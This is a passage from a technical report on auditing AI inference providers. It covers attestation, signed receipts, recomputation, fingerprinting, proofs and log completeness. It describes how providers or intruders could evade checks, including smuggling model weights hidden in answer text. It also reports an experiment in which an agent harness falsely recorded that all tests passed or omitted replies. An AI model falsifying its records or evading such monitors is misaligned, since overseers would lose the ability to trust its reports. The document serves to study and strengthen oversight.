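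The attested program can fill some of these gaps. It can read the GPU's counters and sign the readings, so the provider can no longer alter the collector unnoticed. However, some instruments stop working in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that Nvidia's profiler deliberately disables its tracing of GPU activity in this mode to avoid leaking protected data.

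The program can also hash the weights as it loads them and refuse to serve any that don't match the expected hash. Cai and colleagues describe a service built this way, in which the weights can stay secret but the inference program has to be open source so that users can check it. A provider with a proprietary inference engine could instead show the code to the auditor in confidence. Either way, every software update changes the hash of the virtual machine, and the auditor has to review the changes before accepting the new hash. For a provider that updates its engine every week, these reviews could easily become the most expensive part of the arrangement.

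### From launch to individual answers

Suppose a tenant asks which model produced an answer at 14:03. A quote from that morning's launch doesn't cover the answer. The most direct solution is to generate a new quote for each answer, as PAL\*M, a system built by Chantasantitam and colleagues, does for single prompts. The request includes a challenge that serves as a nonce. The program hashes the prompt, the model, the tokenizer and the response, and the quote covers these hashes, the challenge and the GPU's attestation. For a chat session, PAL\*M also hashes the earlier prompts and responses, because they influence the next answer.

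PAL\*M takes about 0.7 to 1 second to produce the attestations, too long for a service that answers thousands of requests a second. It is faster to attest a signing key once and let the program use it for every answer. The program creates the key pair inside the TEE and has the public key included in the quote. It can then sign a receipt for each answer in well under a millisecond, and anyone who has checked the quote knows which program signed the receipt.

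*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard format for such receipts. A receipt has up to 18 fields and is usually smaller than a kilobyte. The July 2026 version is an individual Internet-Draft, which is one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force and not a standard. Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, wrote the reference software.

| Field | Content | What the auditor can check |
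|---|---|---|
| Issuer, model name, model version, policy version | Labels that the operator chooses | Nothing, beyond comparing them with a list |
| Time | When the answer was finished, by the machine's own clock | Whether it is plausible |
| Receipt number | A unique 16-byte value | Whether it has appeared before |
| Profile | The name of the receipt format | Whether it matches exactly |
| Nonce (optional) | A challenge from whoever wants a fresh receipt | Whether it matches, if the auditor sent it |
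| Model hash | A hash of the model's files | Whether it matches the tested files |
| Hash method (optional) | Whether the hash covers one file, several joined together or a manifest | Whether the same method gives the same hash |
| Request hash and response hash | Hashes of what went in and what came out | Whether they match the tenant's copies |
| Attestation hash | A hash of the hardware's signed attestation | Whether it matches the attestation, which the auditor must obtain and verify |
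| Measurements | Hashes of the software that the machine started | Whether they match the verified attestation |
| Sequence number | A count that restarts with the program | Gaps, though these do not invalidate a receipt |
| Running time and peak memory | Telemetry for this answer | Nothing |
| Security mode | "Production" or "evaluation" | Only whether to reject an "evaluation" receipt |

Tsyrulnikov classes 12 of the 18 fields as self-asserted, meaning that only the program's signature supports them. A signature proves little about such a field. The draft's example receipt passes every check on the receipt itself, yet it reports a running time of 77 milliseconds and a peak memory use of 0 megabytes, which is impossible for a program that has just run a model.

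Supporters of attestation can reasonably reply that an auditor who has read the program knows how it measures memory and would have found the error. The auditor can likewise check how the program produces the request and response hashes, which do not by themselves prove that the model produced this response to this request. A receipt is only as reliable as the program that signed it, so the auditor must confirm that the signing key belongs to the attested program. Tsyrulnikov makes this check mandatory for anyone who presents a receipt as proof that an answer came from a TEE. The auditor must also reject a machine in debug mode and insist on the measurements that identify the inference software, because the format makes them optional on Intel machines.

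A larger gap for AI services is that the draft covers only the CPU. Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode, and leaves combining CPU and GPU evidence to a later version. The reference software completes the full chain of checks only on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, which run models on CPUs. On a Google machine with an H100, it issued receipts, but their attestation hash pointed to one document and the proof of the signing key was in another, which the draft does not accept as proof of a TEE. As of July 2026, therefore, this software could not produce a fully provable receipt for an answer computed on a GPU. PAL\*M covers the GPU, but it is a research prototype.

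### Linking the tested model to the served one

PAL\*M can also attest how a model was trained, fine-tuned, quantized and evaluated before anyone used it. This offers a way around the difficulty Liu and Tsai had reproducing quantized files. If an attested machine performs the conversion, it can hash the files before and after, and the quote then links the two hashes, so nobody has to repeat the conversion. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attested conversion took 813 seconds, compared with 774 seconds without PAL\*M's measurements.

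*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to safety tests. The auditor encrypts its test code and questions, the provider encrypts its weights, and both send them to a TEE whose attestation they have checked. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The provider cannot train its model on the questions because it never sees them, and the weights stay hidden from the auditor. When the model serves customers, another TEE checks that the weights match the published hash before loading them. Each answer comes with an attestation linking the prompt, the response, the model and the test score.

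The prototype used Nitro Enclaves, so everyone involved has to trust AWS as the maker of the hardware. As with CloudTrail, this makes the evidence much weaker if AWS is under audit. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit separately on several manufacturers' hardware so that people can choose which attestation to trust. However, a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then expose the weights.

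### What it costs

Cost was once a strong argument against hardware attestation. Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B in a CPU enclave at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the unquantized model on an Nvidia L40S GPU. They report a cost 21.7 times that of the GPU, but their prices imply that this ratio is for a CPU without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and confidential GPUs are far cheaper.

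| Hardware | Workload | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro Enclave, no GPU (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | 2.2 times the price per token |
| One H100 (Cai and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, one request at a time | 15.4% lower throughput |
| One H100 (Cai and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, 64 requests at once | 2.9% lower throughput |
| Four B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% lower throughput |
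| Eight B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | The same model | About 3% lower throughput |
| Eight B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | Training | 10% to 13% |

The B200 is a Blackwell GPU, one generation after Nvidia's H100. Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on the same machine, first with confidential mode on for both the GPU and the virtual machine, then with it off. They both work at Confidential.ai and may have an interest in reporting low overhead, but they also report that a single GPU lost 35% to 39% of its throughput with a standard version of SGLang, a popular inference engine.

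They traced much of that loss to the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each command passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per token step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as one unit, the slowdown shrank to 4%. With this technique and some fixes to the engine, the loss on a single GPU fell below 1%. At a 3% loss, the example fleet would give up the capacity of about 30 of its 1,000 GPUs.

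Attesting individual answers takes extra time. On an H100 with TDX already on, PAL\*M lengthened a 50-prompt session with Llama-3.1-8B by 13%, from 227 to 256 seconds. (Chantasantitam and colleagues report 11.4% because they divide by the longer time.) In the single-prompt test, the time almost tripled, from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. Hashing took about 27 seconds in the single-prompt test and 28 in the session, presumably almost all of it for the 15 gigabytes of weights. A provider could hash the weights once, when it loads them into protected memory, and reuse the result for every answer until the program restarts.

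## The case for evidence the provider does not write

Signed logs and hardware attestation both let the provider control what enters the record, because it chooses what to sign and which of its GPUs to attest. The third view holds that an audit that relies only on evidence from the audited party is no more trustworthy than that party, so some of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Billing is a good example, because a provider can earn money by overstating usage, and the answer the customer receives shows no sign of it.

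### Three audits of the token bill

AI companies usually charge by the token, and many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Customers pay for that reasoning but often see only a summary, so they cannot count its tokens themselves. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tested three published methods for auditing such bills. It simulated a provider that wants to overcharge and that runs the model, the tokenizer and the billing system, then measured how far the reported count could exceed the true one before the audit flagged it.

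The first two methods, CoIn and PALACE, are for services that hide the reasoning. The third is a statistical test for services that show it. Even visible text does not determine the token count, because a tokenizer can often split the same sentence in several ways.

| Audit | What the auditor checks | What the provider controls | Over-reporting that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether sampled blocks of reasoning fit together and fit the answer | The reasoning it submits | 1,469% on average |
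| PALACE | Whether the count is close to an estimate based on the question and answer | The answer, and the data that trained the estimator | 247% on average |
| Statistical test | Whether the counts for many requests are too high overall | The reported counts | 50.85% over 1,000 requests |

An increase of 1,469% turns an honest $100 bill for reasoning into $1,569. The three figures come from different settings, so they can't be used to rank the audits. The PALACE figure, for example, is the rise in the auditor's own estimate when the auditor trusts training data from the provider.

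CoIn already uses a Merkle tree, one of the main tools of signed logs. The provider has to commit to the hidden reasoning in the tree, so it cannot change the text later, but the tree doesn't show that the model produced that text. The other two audits have a similar gap between what they check and what they are meant to establish. The provider can also run the auditor's check on a draft of its report and submit only a version that passes.

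Auditors can make fabrication harder. When CoIn's auditor chose its scoring model after the provider had committed, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. Hoque and colleagues also consider a small TEE that counts tokens and signs the total. It would settle the count when the reasoning is visible, but when the reasoning is hidden, a provider could still feed the TEE text that the model never wrote. They did not build this defence, and they acknowledge that breaking three audits does not prove that a robust one is impossible. A better plausibility check narrows the range of false reports that pass, but to rule them out the auditor needs evidence tied to the computation itself.

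An auditor can look for such evidence in four ways, and each still requires something from the provider.

| Method | What the auditor must hold | What the provider must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing answers | The exact weights, and suitable hardware or an emulator | A true record of requests, answers and settings |
| Querying as a customer | Sample answers from a copy of the model it trusts | Only the ordinary service |
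| Checking proofs | A commitment to the model it tested | The proofs |
| Timing the machines | A reliable figure for the fastest possible reply | Access to every machine |

### Recomputing sampled answers

An auditor with a copy of the model can rerun a request and compare the results, but even honest runs differ, partly because of chance. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software draws one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the provider records the seed, the auditor can repeat the draw, and only small rounding differences remain.

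Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The test is meant to catch an intruder who controls an inference server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in the wording of ordinary answers. A separate verification server picks logged requests at random and feeds each prompt and its answer through a trusted copy of the model. At every position, it checks whether the recorded seed could plausibly have produced the logged token. It can process the whole answer in one pass, which uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generating the answer token by token.

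Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 500 prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens. Rounding could change the choice of token in only about 2% of cases, and an intruder who wants to avoid detection has to hide information in those few places. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked intruder could send. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives two figures for the false-alarm rate, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. If the rate applies to single tokens, as the scoring suggests, a million honest tokens could trigger up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate or about 100 at the second.

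These results concern smuggling, but the same scores can reveal a substituted model. Rinberg and colleagues cite a companion study that distinguished a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Cai and colleagues' classifiers failed on 8-bit versions. Those are harder to detect than 4-bit versions, but much of the difference in results probably comes from knowing the seed, which lets the auditor work out which token to expect.

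The method depends heavily on the log, which Rinberg and colleagues assume is append-only and correctly records every input, output and seed. They explain that without such a log, an intruder could send an answer without logging it, or log the answer the model should have given while sending the customer something else. Recomputation would find nothing wrong in either case. In their design, the intruder controls the inference server while a different server writes the log, but in an audit the provider controls both. A tenant's saved copy can expose a false entry for that tenant's own request, and a gateway run by an outside party could do the same for all traffic.

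### Matching every bit

A test that allows for rounding differences leaves a dishonest provider some opportunity to cheat. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that auditors can usually remove that opportunity because the differences have identifiable causes.

They arise because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A GPU adds millions of numbers in an order that depends on its design, its software and how many requests it processes together, which is called the batch size. An auditor who wants to reproduce the result exactly needs five facts:

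- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the numerical format the provider serves
- how the provider divides the work among GPUs
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step.

Most of these conditions rarely change, and recording the batch size adds one whole number per step. With the conditions fixed, Cankaya's repeated runs in two popular inference engines matched bit for bit, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions involved some code for models with integer weights, in which parallel parts of the GPU add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found that code that does this has become rare.

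*Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a system for proving AI computations, reports more variation. In its tests, 4 of 20 repeated GPU runs produced different tokens from the same model and input. An unrecorded condition or the kind of code Cankaya identified might explain the differences, but an auditor who insisted on exact matches would have failed an honest provider four times. Auditors should therefore try exact matching on the provider's set-up before relying on it.

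The auditor does not need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs. In a test on 4,000 tokens with Qwen3-4B, a small model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values compared in one attention block, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other. The emulator does not yet cover training or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most leading models.

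Exact matching can also reveal some hidden work. If a provider adds undeclared requests to a batch, the batch size changes, and the rounding in the declared answers often changes with it. But batch size made no difference when the software was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and some newer software keeps results identical at every batch size. Cankaya suggests that a provider could agree, or be required to agree, to use software whose results still vary with batch size.

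The odds of catching a false record are calculated the same way as in spot checks of a signed log. With 3,200 sampled answers, an auditor has a 96% chance of catching a provider that falsifies one record in a thousand, whatever the size of the service. Cankaya estimates that checking that many answers a day, each with about 6,000 tokens including the prompt, would take about 3 server processors for a model with 100 billion active parameters. Emulation raises this at least tenfold, to about 30. For 32,000 answers a day of 100,000 tokens each, the same arithmetic gives roughly 4,600 processors, well above the "tens to hundreds" that Cankaya expects.

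Model weights may be a bigger obstacle than processors, because few companies would give their weights to an outsider. So the auditor would probably have to recompute answers on a machine inside the provider's building, under controls that both sides accept.

### Asking questions as a customer

A company that resells access to other companies' models may not have the weights to share, but an auditor can still open an account and ask questions. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses questions with one-word answers, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100. The answers are characteristic of the model. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while GPT-4o returned several numbers, including 37, 42 and 57.

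Bruckner put ten such tasks to 165 models in four languages, usually 30 times each, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. The distribution of a model's answers served as its fingerprint. To check a provider, the auditor collects one fingerprint from a trusted copy of the model and another from the provider, and accepts the provider's claim to be serving that model if the distance between them is below a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more false claims but also rejects more honest providers. The usual summary of accuracy is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common.

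| Question-and-language combinations | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 7.3% |

The test with 16 combinations takes 240 questions and costs a few cents at most. The whole study, with 326,047 answers, cost $34.44. But at a 7.3% error rate, an auditor who checked 100 honest services would wrongly suspect about seven. The test is therefore suitable for choosing which services to investigate further, but it is not sufficient grounds for accusing one.

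The error rate also somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Bruckner represented an honest service by comparing two halves of the same set of answers, so both halves came from the same mix of providers. Fingerprints matched less well when the reference came from a different provider. In 10 of 34 comparisons between two providers of the same model, the fingerprints were farther apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Some of those providers may have substituted a model, but Bruckner points out that updated weights or permitted quantization could have the same effect. The impostors in the main test were also different models, so the error rate does not measure how well the method detects a quantized copy.

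A provider could imitate the fingerprint. Bruckner argues, without testing this, that matching a model's answers to arbitrary everyday questions would amount to running that model. The argument seems too optimistic, because a provider could send short everyday questions to the real model at almost no cost and answer everything else with a cheaper one.

The need for a trusted copy further limits the method. For a closed model, the obvious reference is the developer's own service. This works when the auditor is checking a reseller, but it is circular when the developer is under audit. The auditor would then have to take the fingerprint during a test of the model that the auditor supervises. The method also excludes models that always reason before answering, because their final word depends on reasoning the auditor cannot see.

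### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof can show that a program ran correctly without anyone rerunning it. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier also learns nothing about the private inputs, so a provider can prove that an answer came from a particular model while keeping the weights secret. To do this, the provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which is in effect a hash of them.

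*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) divides this task by layer, the repeated unit of a language model. Each layer gets its own proof, and hashes link one layer's output to the next layer's input. If the underlying cryptography holds, an auditor who checks every layer of a 32-layer model has about a 3 in 10^37 chance of accepting a false result. An honest provider should always pass. For a 12-layer model, the proofs take up about 83 kilobytes.

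Producing these proofs is slow. The largest complete layer Wang measured had a width of 128 and took 94 seconds to prove on a CPU. At a width of 256, the computer ran out of memory. Wang projects that proving one pass through GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of width 768, would take about 14 minutes with a GPU.

*Seal, Then Sample* reduces the work by committing to the whole computation and proving only part of it. For Llama-2-70B, the system split one inference into 163 chunks and proved five. An ordinary processor checked the proof in 46 seconds without the weights. But the provider's side took 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent running the model in the whole-number arithmetic that the proof requires. Proving so few chunks also makes small changes harder to detect. Any sample exposes a provider that swaps the entire model, because every chunk is then false.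 But if only one chunk is false and the verifier picks five at random, the chance of catching it is about 3%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 97 answers with one false chunk each, or eight weeks of computing on one machine.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead applies proofs to the ordinary, fast version of the model and requires them for very few answers. The provider commits in advance to a high-precision reference model and, with each answer, to the scores used to choose each token. The auditor poses as a customer and reveals itself only after receiving the answer. The provider must then run the reference model on the same sequence of tokens and prove how far the reference model's scores differ from the committed ones. Rounding produces small differences, while substituting a cheaper model produces more large ones.

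Guo and colleagues set the alarm to go off on fewer than one in 100,000 honest answers. At that setting, they detected 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from an 8-bit version. They had too few honest answers to observe any false alarms, so they extrapolated the false-alarm rate from a fitted curve.

Repeated checks make up for the low detection rate. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 answers a day and rejects the provider after four alarms in one day. If the provider uses the 8-bit version for a tenth of its answers, Guo and colleagues put the daily chance of rejection at 30% or more. The provider's chance of avoiding rejection for a month is then well below 1 in 10,000. The auditor would reject an honest provider on at most one day in ten million, if the extrapolated rate is right.

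Recording the scores slowed the service by at most 1%. Checking an audited answer, however, took 400 to 900 times as long as the GPU had taken to produce it. For a service with billions of requests a day, 3,000 checks hardly matter, but for one with a million, they would take more machine time than serving the customers.

Guo and colleagues' prototype did the "proving" inside an Intel TDX enclave, although they present their system as needing no trusted hardware. The speed they measured therefore depends on trusting a chip manufacturer, as hardware attestation does. Replacing the enclave with a zero-knowledge proof would remove that dependence but require much more computation. They also did not test the system on inflated token counts, and instead argue mathematically that such inflation is a special case of model substitution. That argument is weaker evidence than an experiment, given how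 easily the billing audits failed.

A proof can also be valid for a model that does not do the claimed work, so the auditor has to check that the commitment matches the artifact identity of the model it tested.

### Timing the machines

Recomputation, fingerprints and proofs all check a model's answers, so none of them can show that a supposedly idle GPU is not training a model. An auditor could test the GPU itself without trusting any software or key on it. The auditor would send it enough random data to fill nearly all its memory, then ask for hashes of randomly chosen parts and time the replies. If the replies are correct and arrive too quickly for the data to have been fetched from elsewhere, the GPU had no room for a model in training.

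The deadline is hard to set because it must be short enough to catch a cheater but long enough for an honest machine with a slow connection to pass. A GPU can fetch data from its host computer's memory very quickly, so the auditor has to time replies precisely or fill that memory as well.

The test also takes the GPU out of service, and its result covers only the period of the test. Sending 80 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 64 seconds, which is long enough for a provider to move a training job to another machine. The auditor would therefore have to test many GPUs at once, and it would still learn nothing about machines missing from its list.

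### Choosing what to check

Recomputation and proofs are practical because the auditor checks only a small sample of answers. Rinberg and colleagues therefore assume that an adversary can neither predict nor influence which answers the auditor picks. If 1% of answers are false, an auditor who checks 460 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one false answer.

If an auditor uses evidence written by the provider to choose which answers to check, the provider can influence that choice. For example, an auditor who can check only a limited number of answers might recompute those from GPUs with unusual power readings, hoping to find more false ones. A provider that writes those readings can attach ordinary ones to the false answers, so that the auditor uses all 460 checks on honest answers. The auditor would then have no chance of finding a false answer, even though every recomputation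 was correct.

The auditor can still use telemetry to choose some of the answers it checks. If it picks 230 answers at random and uses telemetry to choose another 230, it has a 90% chance of finding a false answer in the random half alone, however misleading the telemetry is. The auditor should draw that half from requests that it or the tenants recorded, because a sample of the provider's log can't include answers the provider left out.

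## Can a log show that nothing was left out?

A provider can give the auditor a misleading log without altering any record, by never recording some events. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if the provider recorded and delivered every event in scope. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints protect integrity well, but they apply only to entries that exist.

Financial auditors test whether recorded sales really happened by picking entries from the books and looking for outside evidence, such as a delivery note. To test whether the books are complete, they work in the opposite direction, starting with the outside evidence and looking for the matching entries.

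Omissions can also be accidental, so an auditor who finds a gap can't assume it was deliberate. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts the literature's interest in immutable logs with the question of whether a ledger stays complete under real load.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a party's own log cannot show that nothing was left out. The argument also applies beyond AI agents, to anyone who keeps their own records. In Zhao's model, the audited party writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave out an action but never invents one. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot change those records.

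A "world" is one possible history of the period, together with the records it produced. The auditor's decision rule takes the records as input and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Suppose a provider claims that its machines ran only inference in March. In one world, they ran three inference jobs, and the provider logged all three. In another, they ran the same three jobs and a training job that the provider did not log. The two logs are identical, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A sound rule can therefore only return "undecidable", which is Zhao's lemma.

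A corollary extends the lemma to any set of records. Suppose that, whatever happened in March, the provider could have run one more training job without changing any independent record the auditor reads. Then a sound rule can never return "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, one extra job could have left the same records, so the lemma applies.

Cryptography does not change this, because if the log is the same in both worlds, its signatures, Merkle root and outside checkpoints can be the same too. Adding more witnesses to the checkpoint would only further confirm that the provider submitted this log.

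Disproving the claim that no training job ran takes much less evidence than supporting it. One authenticated record of a training job refutes the claim, even if every other record is missing. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any training job, wherever it ran.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its architecture's records as "complete by construction", because the architecture produces one for every decision and developers cannot forget to log it. This is better than relying on developers to log each decision, but the records are complete only for decisions that pass through the architecture. An agent started outside it leaves no record there.

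### How realistic are the assumptions?

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is wrong for a provider that inflates its bills. Without this assumption, the impossibility result still holds, because a provider that can invent entries has even more ways to produce the same log from different histories. However, the auditor can no longer treat the provider's log as proof that an event happened.

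Finding an independent writer is a bigger problem. In Zhao's worked example, a firm checks an agent's emails against the log of a mail gateway run by the firm's own IT department. This makes sense when the audit covers only one agent and the team behind it. When the audit covers the whole company, the IT department is part of the audited party, so its gateway log is another provider log. An independent writer needs its own staff, keys and storage, and the provider must not be able to switch off its recording unnoticed.

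Even an honest second writer makes mistakes. A gateway can drop records under load or count a retried request twice where the provider counts it once. The auditor should measure how often the two records disagree on test traffic before treating a disagreement as suspicious.

Zhao's result also does not guarantee that a second writer is enough, because its conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Zhao points out that sufficiency would need more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass. For the claim that an agent logged every external action, Zhao says the evidence cannot establish that no such bypass exists.

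Finally, a sound rule must never be wrong, whereas real auditors accept a small risk of error. Even with that allowance, a log that the provider wrote alone cannot show that it is complete, because nothing in it lets an auditor estimate how much the provider left out. An auditor may still judge a large omission unlikely, for example because dozens of engineers would have to keep quiet about it, but that judgement rests on evidence from outside the log.

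### A test on agent software

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured what agent harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools, miss when they log their own runs. They examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

In the main experiment, the researchers added a hash chain to the record of aider, a coding assistant, and modified the program to write a false record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a sentence that the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. This was the correct result, since nobody had changed the record after aider wrote it.

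A separate process kept a ledger, outside the harness, of every message to and from the model, every program the harness started and every file change. Dai and colleagues then compared the ledger with the record. An item found only in the ledger is an omission, and one found only in the record is an invention or an alteration. This comparison detected the falsehood in all 28 runs.

The test was easy because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In harder tests, they changed one item in each of many records and had the software check each record separately.

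| Test | Omissions found | Inventions and alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 28 falsified runs | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 28 |
| New records, some rules adjusted afterwards | 43 of 44 | 66 of 71 | 1 of 115 |
| New records, all rules fixed in advance | 29 of 30 | 35 of 36 | 0 of 84 |

In the middle row, the software would have wrongly flagged 37 unaltered records if Dai and colleagues had not added exemptions after reading those records. Most of these records ended with a tool's output that the harness never sent back to the model, so the ledger had no copy of it. The last row is the best evidence because the researchers could not adjust the rules to fit its records.

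The comparison also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding assistant, left 37 of 412 tool calls out of its records over 28 runs. Most of the missing calls came from replies that contained several calls. SWE-agent accepts only one call per reply, so it rejected these replies and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving records that looked complete and orderly.

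Dai and colleagues asked two AI models to read aider's records and judge whether they were faithful accounts of the runs. Neither model reliably distinguished records with a missing reply from faithful ones. The first flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful records. The second flagged 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful records.

### From coding assistants to GPU fleets

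The hash chain's failure generalizes fully because it follows from how hash chains work, not from anything particular to aider, but the second writer's success generalizes less well.

Dai and colleagues distrusted the harness but assumed that the operator, who ran the test environment and kept the ledger, was honest. In the runs with rules fixed in advance, they confined the harness to a network whose only exit was through their logging proxy, and no connection bypassed it. A provider fills both roles, harness and operator. It owns the building, the network and probably the machine that would run the second writer's software.

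They also checked the ledger against copies held by the company that served the model, and all 708 calls in those runs matched byte for byte. This is good evidence about a harness, but in an audit of the model company, those copies would be the log under test. The copies were also incomplete in later runs with two other harnesses, where the company returned only 426 of 584 calls.

A coding assistant has to call its model to do anything, so a proxy on that connection can record all the model's work. A GPU, however, can train for days on data already in the building without sending anything through a gateway. Comparing a log with gateway traffic therefore works much better for the provider's request log than for its GPU telemetry. A gateway can hash each request and response and check for the same hashes in the log, but it has no independent measurement to compare with the power draw logged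 for GPU 417.

The experiment was also small. Its tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and its 84 runs included fewer model calls in total than the number of records the example fleet sends in one minute. At the fleet's scale, even a low rate of false mismatches would give the auditor many cases to investigate.

### Counting the records that should exist

The auditor can look for gaps in the provider's own records before bringing in a second writer. Sequence numbers are the simplest method. If GPU 417 numbers its records from 1 at midnight and the 14:03 record is number 844, deleting that record leaves 843 followed by 845. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a numbered hash chain, protected by a secret key, in 500 trials with five kinds of tampering, including deletion and reordering. The chain revealed the tampering in every trial. But all the trials tampered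 with existing entries, so they didn't test for a collector that ignores an event before numbering it, which leaves no gap.

Deleting records from the end of a log leaves no gap either. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, explains that the first part of a valid hash chain is itself a valid chain. A verifier therefore needs the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source. The auditor can work out the number of minute-by-minute records, because each GPU should send 1,440 a day, but nobody can predict how many requests customers will send.

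Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combine several of these protections in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their recorder numbers every event, chains the events together and links each batch to the one before, so deleting even a whole batch leaves a mismatch. It detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests. But they explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because the recorder cannot guarantee that every event reaches it.

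A sequence number is stronger evidence if an attested program assigns it before releasing each answer. The provider then cannot leave a request on that machine out of the log unnoticed, as long as the hardware protects the program from the machine's owner. The provider can still send the request to another machine.

A heartbeat is a message that a machine sends at regular intervals even when it has nothing to report. Without heartbeats, an auditor cannot distinguish a machine that has nothing to report from one whose reports have been suppressed. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) illustrates this with models that continue to learn in service and report only after their behaviour has changed enough. In a simulation of 500 steps, a model that never changed sent no reports, a slow learner sent 29 and a fast learner sent 128. A provider could make the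 fast learner look unchanged by suppressing all 128 reports.

The fleet's minute-by-minute records already serve as heartbeats, so a GPU that stops sending them is noticeable within a minute or two. But a heartbeat shows only that the program sending it was running. A GPU can keep sending records that report no activity while it trains a model.

Cumulative counters, which are totals that only go up, can reveal activity between records. One example is the total energy a GPU has used. Suppose a collector records the GPU's power once a minute, but times each reading for a quiet moment. Over an hour, the 60 readings average 300 watts, which implies that the GPU used 300 watt-hours. If the energy counter rose by 600 watt-hours in that hour, the readings were not representative.

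The counter does not show what the extra energy was used for, and it resets to zero after some events, such as reloading the driver. A provider could use a reset to hide an hour of work, so the auditor needs a record of every reset and a reading from just before it. A provider that controls the driver can also falsify the total and the individual readings so that they agree.

All these methods apply to one machine at a time, and the auditor has to know that the machine exists. An inventory lists every GPU with its serial number and public key. If 1,000 GPUs are on the list and 990 send records, the auditor knows which ten to ask about. If the provider leaves those ten off the list, all 990 listed GPUs report and nothing appears to be missing.

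The auditor should therefore build the inventory from sources that the provider did not produce, such as the manufacturer's sales records, delivery papers and a physical count. Each of these sources has gaps. Sales records do not show where a chip is now, and they may not include GPUs that the provider rents or bought second-hand. A physical count covers only the rooms that the auditor enters.

### Reconciling two records

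Suppose an outside party runs a gateway through which all customer requests pass. On one day the gateway records 1,000,000 requests, and the provider's log has 999,500. The difference of 500 could be mistaken for a network fault. Matching the requests one by one shows that only 998,900 appear in both records, so the provider left out 1,100 requests and added 600 that the gateway never recorded. Comparing only the totals would have missed most of the problem. If the provider had invented 1,100 entries, the totals would have matched and the comparison would have found nothing wrong.

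Exact matching takes little storage or computing power. The gateway's hashes of a million requests take up 32 megabytes, and a laptop can compare them with the provider's log in seconds. In Dai and colleagues' tests, their proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

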